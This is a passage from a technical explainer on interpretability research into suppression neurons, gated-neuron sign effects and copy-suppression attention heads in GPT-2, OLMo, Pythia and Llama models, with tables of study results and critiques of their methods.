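Gurnee and colleagues tested whether five GPT-2 models with suppression neurons at the same depth also have the same suppression neurons. To compare when neurons fire, they ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and computed the correlation between the activations of every neuron in one model and every neuron in each of the others. For GPT-2 medium, that is about 9.7 billion correlations for each pair of models. Storing the activations for one pair would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept running totals and calculated the correlations from those at the end.

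With so many candidates, a neuron will have a fairly good match somewhere by chance. To measure how good a chance match can be, they multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which replaces the real neurons with arbitrary mixtures of them, and searched for the best match among the mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is its highest correlation with a real neuron minus its highest correlation with a mixture, averaged over the four other models. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

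| Model | Layers × neurons per layer | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24 × 4,096 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 × 3,072 | 1.26% |
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 3,072 | 4.16% |

(The count for GPT-2 medium is 1,253 out of 98,304, which is nearer 1.27%.) The paper suggests that larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons. The table gives little support for this, because the share differs by a factor of three between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which have the same number of layers and neurons.

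Few neurons are universal, meaning that they have close counterparts in the other models, but those that are tend to be easy to interpret. They fire rarely and strongly, and their weights are large even though training penalised large weights. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, almost all the universal neurons are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. But a suppression neuron could fail to be universal, for instance if one model uses a single neuron for all years while another uses three.

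When training produces these neurons is a separate question, and Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, looked into it by repeating the test on five GPT-2 small models at three points in training. They used 5 million tokens and compared the reference model with one other model at a time. The share of universal neurons depends a great deal on the threshold:

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
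|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At each threshold, the share of neurons that are universal a quarter of the way through training is already more than 80% of the share at three quarters. More than 80% of the neurons that are universal at one checkpoint are still universal at the next. In the last two layers the figure is more than 90%, while the middle layers change more. The study doesn't analyze suppression neurons separately, but if GPT-2 small resembles GPT-2 medium, the universal neurons in its last two layers are mostly prediction, suppression and partition neurons. That would mean a network forms them early and keeps them. Most of the growth happens before the first checkpoint, so the study can't show whether suppression neurons form later than prediction neurons.

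Nandan's group also switched neurons off by setting their output to zero. Removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions a great deal and raised its loss, while removing the others hardly changed the predictions. The paper describes the second group as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total, but it is hard to believe that GPT-2 could lose so many with so little damage. The control group was probably smaller, though the paper doesn't give its size. We can learn little about suppression neurons from this result, because much of the damage came from universal neurons in the first layer, where GPT-2's token detectors are common.

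### They fire when the token they suppress is about to come

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one that they suppress. For example, the neuron that lowers the probability of years is much more likely to be active just before "1970" than before a word that isn't a year, although one would expect it to fire where a year would be wrong. Whenever it fires before a year, it lowers the probability of the correct token.

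Even so, most of the neuron's firings may come before tokens that aren't years. Suppose 1% of tokens are years, and the neuron fires at half of the positions before a year and at 2% of all other positions. It is 25 times as likely to fire before a year, but about 80% of its firings come before something else, because there are so many more of those positions. We would need both rates for a real neuron to know whether it lowers the correct token more often than a wrong one. The published plots group activations by the true next token but don't show which happens more often.

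Lad and colleagues found a similar link with the ending "-ing". They collected passages of 24 tokens, half of them followed by the token "ing", and trained probes to tell the two groups apart from the activations of the 32 most active prediction and suppression neurons. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and did about as well as the model. Probes on several neurons did better, and some beat the model. The comparison slightly favors the probes, since a probe only has to distinguish two outcomes while the model has to predict one of 50,257 tokens. Still, it confirms that a suppression neuron's activation is a good indicator of whether its token comes next.

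According to Gurnee's group, the network uses that information to push the token down for calibration, which means matching the model's confidence to how often it is right.

### Inside the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small

Weights and firing patterns leave open how much these neurons matter to the output. The most detailed evidence for a final layer comes from *Darkness Visible*, which sorts all 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small into groups and removes the groups one at a time. The sorting starts from a neuron called N2123, which is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, typically at fragments of words, where the model has little idea of what comes next. Twenty neurons fall into three groups by how often they fire at those positions:

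- Five "Core" neurons, N2123 among them, fire almost every time and raise common function words such as "the", "in" and "and".
- Ten "Differentiators" fire between 35% and 88% of the time. They lower wrong candidates and help to complete broken-up words.
- Five "Specialists" fire less often and respond to boundaries such as paragraph breaks.

Two of the Differentiators, N584 and N2378, work as a suppression pair. Both fire at 89% of the positions where at least one of them fires.

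The test used 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text, and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss in nats.

| Neurons set to zero | Number | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 31.79 | |
| Core | 5 | 31.86 | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 32.20 | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 31.69 | −0.3% |
| all three groups | 20 | 32.44 | +2.1% |

The Differentiators matter most, although the Core neurons write a much larger vector into the residual stream. A 1.3% rise in perplexity is about 0.013 nats per token, which is small, but ten neurons are only 0.3% of the layer. The groups serve as controls for each other, though a random set of ten equally active neurons would have been a stricter control.

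One example in the paper uses the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the". Before the last MLP layer, the top prediction is "moon". Adding only the Core neurons' output shifts the prediction towards "the", which would repeat the prompt's last word. The Differentiators then lower wrong candidates, and the remaining 3,000 or so neurons restore "moon". Ten of twelve prompts follow this pattern. The steps are only an order for adding up the outputs, because all the neurons in a layer write their output at once, and the model never actually predicts a second "the".

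The layer often lowers the probability of the correct token too. The paper identifies seven "consensus" neurons that tend to fire together in ordinary, predictable text. At the 38% of positions where all seven fire, the layer reduces the probability of the correct token by 0.020 on average, but at the few positions where none of them fires, it raises that probability by 0.187. These figures cover all the neurons in the layer, so they don't measure how much of the reduction comes from suppression.

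The Differentiators may not be suppression neurons in Gurnee's sense. *Darkness Visible* groups neurons by how often they fire alongside N2123, without using skew or kurtosis, so a Differentiator may lower tokens other than those in a fixed group such as "years". The overlap would be easy to check, since both methods apply to the same public model. *Darkness Visible* tested one small model on encyclopedic text and found no similar structure in the other 11 layers. It predicts that deeper models have the same structure in their last layer, but this hasn't been tested.

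### What the weights leave out

The method relies on the logit effect, so its main limitation is that it misses neurons that act through later layers. Counts of suppression neurons therefore include only those that suppress tokens directly.

The cut-offs are also arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues write that there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal, and moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the share of universal neurons in Nandan's study almost fivefold. The kurtosis cut-off of 10 is arbitrary too. In the made-up examples, a neuron that lowers 100 tokens by 1 passes when the random effects on all tokens have a standard deviation of 0.1 but fails when it is 0.2, even though those 100 tokens still stand out by about five standard deviations. A neuron that cleanly lowers 5,000 tokens also fails. If a neuron lowers 100 tokens and raises 100 others equally, its kurtosis is about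 250 but its skew is zero, so it fits neither label.

High kurtosis does seem to reflect something a neuron has learned. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) compared neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. Kurtosis also rose sharply early in the training of OLMo-2 7B, mainly in the middle and final layers.

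A cut-off on kurtosis can miss neurons that suppress groups of tokens, because a low score often means that a neuron mixes several concepts, each of which would score highly by itself. Avrahamy and colleagues search for high-kurtosis directions close to a neuron's weight vector, and they can often split one neuron into several readable parts. A neuron that lowers the probability of years in one context and does four unrelated things in others could pass for noise in Gurnee's test. A high score can also mislead. An outlier on a single token gives a kurtosis of about 50,000, and some vocabularies contain "glitch tokens", which were so rare in training that their vectors have extreme lengths. Avrahamy's group had to exclude these tokens from their search. Gurnee's use of cosines removes the effect of a vector's length, but not the effect of an odd direction.

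Suppression can also happen without any suppression neuron that the method would find. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a task in which the late layers of a model lower the probability of the wrong answer. The researchers guessed that the MLPs in layers 28 to 35 were responsible and tested this on 160 pairs of contrasting prompts by patching, which means replacing a layer's output on one prompt with its output on the other. No single MLP layer had a large suppressing effect, and in the layers that mattered most, the MLPs did more to raise the right answer than to lower the wrong one. The suppression seemed to be the sum of many small contributions from attention and MLP layers. The experiment covers only one task, but it suggests that counting a layer's suppression neurons is not a reliable way to infer the layer's function.

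The count also gives a neuron that fires once in a million tokens the same weight as one that fires on every tenth.

The direction of the effect depends on the sign of the activation. In GPT-2 this hardly matters, because the activation never falls below about −0.17. At that value, a neuron that lowers year tokens by 1 per unit of activation would raise them by 0.17. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that gated neurons, which Llama, OLMo and Gemma use, can have strongly negative activations. Such a neuron then raises the tokens that it would appear to suppress based on its weights.

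## Do models with gated neurons have them too?

A neuron in GPT-2, OPT or Pythia reads one direction in the residual stream. A neuron in Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Mistral or Qwen reads two and multiplies the results, so it adds to the stream

$$\text{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x) \times (w_{in} \cdot x) \times w_{out}.$$

Here $x$ is the normalised residual stream and $w_{out}$ is the output vector, as before. The dot product with $w_{gate}$ is the gate input, and the dot product with $w_{in}$ is the linear input. Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU,

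$$\text{Swish}(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

and Gemma uses GELU in its place. Either function opens the gate when the gate input is positive and nearly closes it when the input is negative. The linear input passes through no such function, so it can be strongly negative as easily as strongly positive.

### Both signs in one neuron

Suppose a neuron's gate input is 3 and its linear input is −2. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts 5.7 times its output vector from the stream. If the linear input is +2 instead, the neuron adds the same amount. A closed gate also lets a little through, because Swish dips to about −0.28 below zero, and GELU to about −0.17. For a made-up neuron whose output vector lowers year tokens by 1 per unit of activation, the four combinations give:

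| Gate input | Linear input | Activation | Change in the logits of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | +5.7 | −5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | +5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | +0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | +0.54 | −0.54 |

So in a gated model, a "suppression neuron" suppresses tokens when its activation has one sign and promotes the same tokens when it has the other.

Reversing both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ leaves a gated neuron's output unchanged, so the same neuron can have a logit effect with a skew of −22 or +22, depending on an accident of training. Gurnee's test for suppression neurons relies on the sign of the skew, so Gerstner and Schütze adjust it by multiplying the skew by the cosine between $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$. If the two vectors point in similar directions, the linear input, and so the activation, should usually be positive when the gate is open. Gerstner and Schütze admit that this guess at a neuron's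 usual sign is not very trustworthy.

With this rule, OLMo-7B has 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons among its 352,256, mostly in the final layers. That is 0.5% of the total, but the kurtosis cut-off was about 234, much stricter than the 10 that Gurnee's group used for GPT-2. So gated models do have late neurons whose output acts on a small set of tokens. The three-to-one ratio of prediction to suppression neurons is less reliable, because the labels depend on the guessed sign.

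One of these neurons uses both positive and negative activations in a way that makes sense. Neuron 30.10972 (layer 30, neuron 10,972, counting from zero) acts on the token "when". Its gate opens when the residual stream points away from "when". Its linear input depends on whether time-related tokens such as "timing" and "dates" are likely, so the neuron promotes "when" if they are and suppresses it further if they aren't. In a sample of 20 million tokens, its strongest activation was 6.14 in the promoting direction and 2.67 in the suppressing direction. A list of its logit effects shows a large outlier at "when" but can't show that the linear input determines the direction.

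### Six classes of gated neuron

Gerstner and Schütze sorted the neurons of 12 gated models by comparing the directions that each neuron reads with the direction it writes. The models are from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families and have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. The comparison needs only the weights and takes less than a minute per model.

It rests on two cosines. When the cosine between $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ is positive, a neuron with an open gate adds more of what its linear input reads, and when the cosine is negative, it takes some away. For the cosine between $w_{gate}$ and $w_{out}$ only the size matters, since reversing the signs of $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ would flip it without changing the neuron. Gerstner and Schütze treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is beyond 0.5 or −0.5, which gives six classes:

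| Class | Linear input and output | Gate and output (size) | Effect with the gate open | Share of OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | adds to a direction that both inputs read | 0.1% |
| conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | adds to the linear input's direction if a separate condition holds | 34.7% |
| depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | removes a direction that both inputs read | 0.2% |
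| conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | removes the linear input's direction if a separate condition holds | 3.5% |
| proportional change | in between | above 0.5 | adds or removes the gate's direction, as the linear input dictates | 6.8% |
| orthogonal output | in between | below 0.5 | writes a direction unlike either input | 54.6% |

For example, when "review" is present in the stream, an enrichment neuron adds more of it and a depletion neuron subtracts some of it. A conditional depletion neuron might subtract it only where the stream also indicates that a verb comes next.

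Conditional enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers of every model. In Llama-3.2-3B, half the neurons in layers 7 to 11 write along a direction they read. Across the whole model a quarter do, and more than 80% of those are conditional enrichment neurons. Few late neurons write along a direction they read, and those that do are often proportional change or depletion neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between linear input and output falls below zero in the late layers. Some models, especially the OLMo family, also have a group of conditional depletion neurons just after the enrichment-heavy layers. In OLMo-1B, these make up 17% of layer 9 of 16.

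The threshold of 0.5 is permissive. At that cosine, only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the direction the neuron reads, so an enrichment neuron for "Ireland" may mostly write related concepts such as "Dublin". Many neurons in the orthogonal class also have a weak positive cosine, so there is no clear gap between the classes. A different threshold would change the shares in the table, but the medians would still go from positive to negative.

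Most gated neurons have a gate vector and a linear input vector at nearly right angles to each other, even when both respond to the same word. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. In a two-dimensional example, the gate vector is (1, 0), the linear input vector is (0, 1) and the direction for a word is (1, 1), which has a cosine of about 0.71 with each vector. A neuron that reads only (1, 0) responds to half of all inputs, while the double-checking neuron has a strong positive activation only in the quarter where both coordinates are positive. Neuron 28.9766, which raises "well", works this way, and its strongest activation in the sample came on "Oh" just before ", well".

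In OLMo-7B, the neurons that suppress a group of tokens are almost never the ones that write against what they read. Of the 410 neurons labelled as suppression neurons, 206 are proportional change neurons, 203 are orthogonal output neurons, and only one falls into any of the depletion classes. Among the depletion neurons, 187 are labelled "prediction" and none "suppression".

### The neuron for "again"

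Neuron 31.9634 is in the last layer of OLMo-7B, so its logit effect describes it well. It is the depletion neuron with the highest kurtosis, and the tokens it acts on are "again" and a few close variants. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for looking at gated neurons, give its weights as follows: $w_{out}$ points towards "again", and $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$ both point away from it. (Their earlier paper gives $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ with the opposite signs, which describes the same neuron.)

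Judging by these weights, the gate should open when the stream points away from "again". The linear input would then also be positive, and the neuron would add "again" back to the stream, so the sign rule classes it as a prediction neuron. OLMo-7B has 73 depletion neurons of this type with the prediction label, and in all of them the gate opens when the stream points away from their tokens. None of the model's strongly token-specific depletion neurons has a gate that opens on a likely token and an output that then pushes that token down, though one might expect to find such neurons.

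The activations contradict the prediction from the weights. GLUScope records how often each combination of signs occurs in 20 million tokens of OLMo's training data, and what the strongest cases look like:

| Gate input | Linear input | Share of tokens | Effect on "again" | Strongest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | lowers it | the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
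| negative | negative | 17.3% | raises it weakly | "again" is correct or plausible, for example after "once" |
| positive | positive | 15.0% together with the last row | raises it | no clear pattern |
| negative | positive | | lowers it weakly | no clear pattern |

So the neuron lowers "again" on about two thirds of all tokens. The cosine between $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$ is 0.72, an angle of about 44 degrees. If the residual stream pointed in random directions, the two inputs would have opposite signs on about a quarter of tokens, but they do on more than two thirds. The weights of a gated neuron don't reliably predict the sign of its activation because the stream is far from random, and a component common to many tokens can keep one input positive and the other negative.

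In the common case, the neuron activates most strongly where the text continues with an adverb that could compete with "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron keeps the model from choosing "again" when it should choose "meanwhile". This fits what Gurnee's group saw in GPT-2, where suppression neurons fire when the tokens they suppress are plausible.

In the second row of the table, the same neuron promotes "again" instead of suppressing it. After "once", the stream already leans towards "again", so both the gate input and the linear input are negative. Swish turns the negative gate input into a small negative number. Multiplying this by the negative linear input gives a positive activation, so the neuron adds a little more "again". These activations reach at most 1.58, compared with 5.12 in the suppressing direction. A list of the neuron's strongest activations would omit them,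 although they are the ones most clearly connected with the word. Nobody has measured how much they change the probability of "again".

The third row is the hardest to explain. The largest of these activations, 3.48, occurs on "door" in a passage that continues with "often". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the stream sometimes points away from "again" by accident, because a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions and their directions overlap. The neuron would then be correcting for this.

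The class name is also misleading for neuron 29.10900, a conditional depletion neuron that acts on "these". Its strongest activations promote the token by removing its opposite from the residual stream. The neuron activates when "today" or "nowadays" is likely and "these" is not, as in a sentence about how social media tools come and go, where "these days" would fit.

### Late in newer models, early in older ones

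In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, the neurons whose output vectors most oppose their inputs are mainly in the first quarter of the network, and OPT's token detectors are in the first half. In the 12 gated models, clear depletion appears mostly in the last few layers. Gerstner and Schütze attribute this difference to the architecture and conclude that models with gated neurons have a quite different internal structure from older ones.

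Their comparison can't establish that, because the gated models are also newer and trained on more text, and none of them has an otherwise identical ungated version. The OPT result isn't directly comparable either, since Voita and colleagues identified the token detectors by their firing patterns and didn't compute the cosine between input and output weights.

*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) gives better evidence for the architectural explanation, from ten gated and four ungated models. It builds on a finding by Patrawala and colleagues (2025) that what one layer adds to the stream tends to point against what the previous layer added, partly cancelling it. Patrawala's group interpreted this as one layer proposing features and the next rejecting the unsuitable ones. To test this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan deleted the previous layer's output from the next MLP layer's input and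 measured how the MLP's output changed. In all ten gated models, the part of the MLP's output that opposed the previous layer came mostly from neurons with closed gates.

The mechanism takes one line of arithmetic. Let a gated neuron read and write the same direction, and let the stream have a component $c$ along it. Leaving out the layer norm,

$$c' = c\,\bigl(1 + \text{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x)\bigr).$$

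With a gate input of 3, the component grows to 3.86 times its size, and with a gate input of −1, it shrinks to 0.73 times. An enrichment neuron therefore acts as a mild depletion neuron when its gate is closed. It then shrinks both positive and negative components, which would take two ReLU neurons.

A GPT-2 neuron can't do this. When its input is negative, its activation is a small number that hardly depends on how much of the direction is present, so it can't subtract in proportion. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M the same shrinking comes from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights, which are the neurons Gurnee's group had noticed. (OPT-1.3B doesn't shrink what it reads on average, despite its detectors, which suggests that they act on too few directions to affect the average.)

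In the ten gated models, 62% to 83% of gates are closed at any given token. In the layers studied, from about an eighth to five eighths of the way through the network, 53% to 91% of neurons have output weights that lean towards their linear input. GLUScope's data also show a strong negative correlation between that lean and how often a neuron's gate is open. So the conditional enrichment neurons that dominate the early-middle layers remove a little of what they read most of the time. Together, the closed neurons that lean this way remove 10% to 47% of an average direction per layer.

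The interventions support this account. In the main one, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for another 249 million tokens while gradually reducing the negative part of Swish to zero. They trained a control copy on the same batches with Swish unchanged.

| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Cosine between neighbouring layers' outputs | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| before the extra training | −0.184 | |
| after it, Swish unchanged | −0.170 | 2.723 |
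| after it, negative part removed | +0.021 | 2.888 |

The cancellation disappeared, and the model didn't rebuild it with depletion neurons during the last 118 million tokens. Llama-3.2-1B behaved the same way, and its loss rose by 0.341 nats. In small models trained from scratch without the negative part, the shrinking was 32% as strong as in matching models that kept it, and all of it came from neurons whose output weights opposed their inputs. So a network without leaky gates partly falls back on the method GPT-2 uses. OLMo-1B seems to go the other way during training, since its shrinking comes first from open neurons with opposed weights and later from closed gates.

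This explains why early layers of gated models need few depletion neurons, but not why depletion neurons appear in the last layers, which lie outside the range that Dam and Gopalakrishnan mainly studied. The shrinking also doesn't suppress particular candidate tokens, because the next MLP layer reduces the previous layer's output slightly less than it reduces that layer's output at a different token. Dam and Gopalakrishnan conclude that cancellation between layers is weak evidence about which features a model rejects.

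Gerstner and Schütze (2025) suggested that late depletion neurons clear away attributes the next prediction doesn't need, but they ran no ablations and left the test to future work. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, the follow-up, *Weakening Neurons* (Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons with opposed input and output weights have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. The "again" neuron reinforces its word in that state. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) also argues that models use the negative side of Swish and GELU. Zeroing only the negative inputs to these functions in a small set of neurons made the models worse at grammar. An experiment that looks only at a late gated neuron's largest activations will therefore miss part of what the neuron does to its tokens.

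### Is a single neuron the right unit?

Neuron 31.9634 has a recognisable function in two of its four sign combinations and none in the others, which raises an old dispute about whether single neurons are sensible units to describe. Gerstner and Schütze summarise the case against. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so a direction that carries meaning may be spread over several neurons. Since 2022 many researchers have therefore studied sparse autoencoders instead, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a very large dictionary. The case for studying neurons has grown stronger because several studies in 2025 found that these features don't always outperform simpler methods.

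The method by which Avrahamy and colleagues split one neuron into several readable parts accepts that a neuron can mix concepts but looks for them in its weights. They call the parts vocabulary channels. To find one, the method:

1. Takes a weight vector $w$ and reflects it into a new vector $v$ of the same length.
2. Adjusts the reflection to make $v$'s effect on the vocabulary as concentrated as possible while keeping $v$ close to $w$. With $z$ the list of $v$'s products with all the token vectors, it minimises

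$$-\lambda \log\bigl(1 + \text{kurtosis}(z)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(w, v).$$

3. Masks the tokens that contributed most to the kurtosis, so that the next search finds something else, and starts again.

They ran 50 rounds per vector on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. Combining the channels reproduced the original vector with a cosine above 0.95. That alone is weak evidence that the channels are meaningful, because the second part of the formula keeps every channel near the vector it came from.

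A better test is whether a channel predicts what activates the neuron. For each channel of the gate vector, a language model wrote a description. It then wrote 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron activated significantly more on the texts that fit.

| Model and layer | Vocabulary channels | Sparse autoencoder features (best variant) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
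| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

The channels did better than the features in every layer, though in Gemma more than half of the channels failed. Avrahamy's group also removed single channels from a neuron's weights by subtracting the component of $w$ along $v$. This stopped the matching responses, or the promotion of the matching tokens, and left the neuron's other behaviour in place.

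With this kind of edit, an experimenter could remove only the part of a late suppression neuron that acts on years, which would separate the suppression from whatever else the neuron does. Nobody appears to have tried it. The published tests also don't examine the sign of a neuron's output. Avrahamy's group said they studied the gate vector because gate activations are mostly positive, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan found most gates closed in ten models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The linear input decides whether an open neuron adds or subtracts its output, so the gate's channels show when a neuron acts but not whether it raises or lowers its tokens.

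One answer is to count the two signs of a gated neuron as two units. Dam and Gopalakrishnan cite a 2026 result by Shabalin and Piotrowski on transcoders, which researchers train to imitate an MLP layer using sparser units. Many of the units a transcoder learned were single gated neurons split by the sign of their activation. This suggests that some neurons look muddled because researchers have averaged two clear functions into one. The "again" neuron suggests that two units may be too few, since its positive and negative activations each come from two different combinations of inputs.

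Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject-verb agreement, for instance choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they looked for small circuits, which are sets of units that reproduce a behaviour when everything else is fixed at its average value. They ranked units by their estimated influence on the output, using 300 pairs of sentences per task, and tested the result on 40 new pairs.

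About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and fixing those 200 at their average activations nearly abolished it. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features need about as many features. Neurons did worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured the MLP layer's output vector instead of the neurons' activations, which made the circuits about a hundred times larger. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small sets of neurons carried out the step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

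The agreement circuit is small, but its neurons could still do several unrelated things in other texts. Arora and colleagues tested each circuit only on the task for which they built it. They did show that a few neurons can strongly affect a particular choice between tokens, so researchers can test suppression neurons by ablation without waiting for a better unit of analysis.

Such a test would need a different measure. Arora's group scored circuits by the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. When "are" is correct, a neuron that raises its logit by 1 gets the same score as a neuron that lowers the logit of "is" by 1. The 200 neurons may therefore include many that suppress the wrong form, but this measure can't identify them. Recording each verb's logit relative to the vocabulary average, before and after removing each neuron, would distinguish the two kinds of neuron.

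## What else in a network pushes tokens down?

A token can lose probability without any suppression neuron firing. Some attention heads lower the logits of words that earlier layers predicted by copying from the text, and two kinds of neuron in the late layers shift the logits of the whole vocabulary at once. An experimenter who measures only the drop in a token's probability could mistake any of these for a suppression neuron.

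### A head that lowers predicted copies

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it scores that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted sum of what it reads from those positions to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7, head 7 of layer 10, counting both from zero. They concluded that it mainly makes a token less likely when earlier layers predict that token and it already appears in the text.

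Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. The layers below predict "love", copying it from earlier in the sentence.
2. At "and", the residual stream now points towards "love" as the next token. The head compares this with every position so far, finds a match at "love" and attends to it.
3. The head writes a vector that points away from "love" in the unembedding. The logit of "love" falls, and "war" becomes the top prediction.

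Without the head, GPT-2 small continues with "love and love".

The head lowers a token only if earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. If the sentence began "All's fair in war and", the head could not lower "love", however strongly the model predicted it, because there would be no "love" to attend to. A token detector at the same position would respond to "and" by lowering "and". L10H7 might do the same if earlier layers predicted a second "and", since a head can also attend to the current position and the same three steps would apply. The head would then help prevent doubled words, and one could test this by switching it off and counting how many appear.

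McDougall's group first tested the steps on the weights. To see what the head writes, they assumed that it attends to a single token and computed the effect on every logit. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens that the head lowered most. To see what the head attends to, they assumed that the stream points exactly towards one predicted token and computed the head's attention score for every token that might appear in the text. For 95.7% of predicted tokens, that same token scored highest.

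GPT-2 small uses one matrix to embed and unembed, so a head that attends to copies of the current token might also pass this second test. The group repeated the test with the representation of a current token in place of a predicted one, and the match was much weaker. On real text, the head behaved much as expected from its weights. In 78.2% of cases where it attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it lowered most.

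The figure most often quoted for this head, 76.9%, comes from an ablation that removes everything except copy suppression. The researchers kept the head's output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly at that point. From that output they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

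$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped-down head}}}{D_{\text{mean-ablated head}}}.$$

If mean ablation moved the predictions by 0.100 nats on average, a score of 76.9% would mean that the stripped-down head moved them by only 0.023 nats. Restricting only the output gave 81.1%, and restricting only the attention gave 95.2%. In the 1% of cases where the head matters most, the full restriction explained 88.1%. This is strong evidence for an explanation of a single component, since the test covers ordinary web text instead of a few chosen prompts. The results don't predict how strongly the head will act in a given sentence, and McDougall and colleagues don't explain this.

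Copy suppression also accounts for heads that seemed to work against the model. Wang and colleagues had studied sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and Mary then gives some milk to somebody. The missing last word is "John", and they found that some heads lowered "John". Earlier heads have copied "John" into the prediction, and "John" is in the text, so L10H7 lowers it even though it is correct. (If an experimenter removes those earlier heads, L10H7 has less to suppress, which is one source of self-repair.)

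Olsson and colleagues described "anti-induction" heads. When "Barack" appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the "Obama" that followed it before and makes "Obama" more likely. An anti-induction head attends to the same token but makes "Obama" less likely. The copy suppression account explains this without a special mechanism for repeated prefixes, because "Obama" is a predicted token that the text already contains. Scores for anti-induction and copy suppression correlate strongly among heads that show both.

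### Copy suppression in other models

The best recent evidence on whether the finding extends beyond one head in a small model comes from Dahiya and Blondin's *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which followed three Pythia models through training. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", and compared the logits of the two names. In each finished model, they found the head where substituting the average output hurt this comparison most, and traced it back to the checkpoint where the model did worst.

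| Model | Head | Attention to the second "John", worst checkpoint | Attention at the end | Direct push on "John", worst checkpoint | Direct push at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | 0.009 | 0.934 | −0.03 | −6.22 |
| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | 0.062 | 0.336 | −0.005 | −2.10 |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | 0.014 | 0.527 | −0.025 | −7.27 |

Early in training, the models prefer the wrong name. At its worst point, Pythia-160M chose the correct name only 32% of the time, although its loss on ordinary text was falling throughout. Some heads were already copying "John" forward, but the head that would later suppress it was nearly inactive. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced only that head's parameters in the early model with their final values, the gap between the early and final preferences shrank by 35% in the 160M model, 68% in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model.

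Heads that lower a repeated name also develop in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. What triggers them is less certain than what triggers L10H7. The experiments show where the heads attend and what they write, but a head could attend to "John" either because earlier layers predict it or because it occurs twice. Two retrained GPT-2 models showed the same order of development, with a different suppressing head in each.

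A head whose weights look like copy suppression may not be reacting to an earlier prediction. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), tiny models trained to sort lists develop one head that copies tokens and another that attends to the same tokens and lowers their logits. The two heads work in parallel, so the second cannot react to the first one's prediction. It seems to make small corrections to the copying head's output instead.

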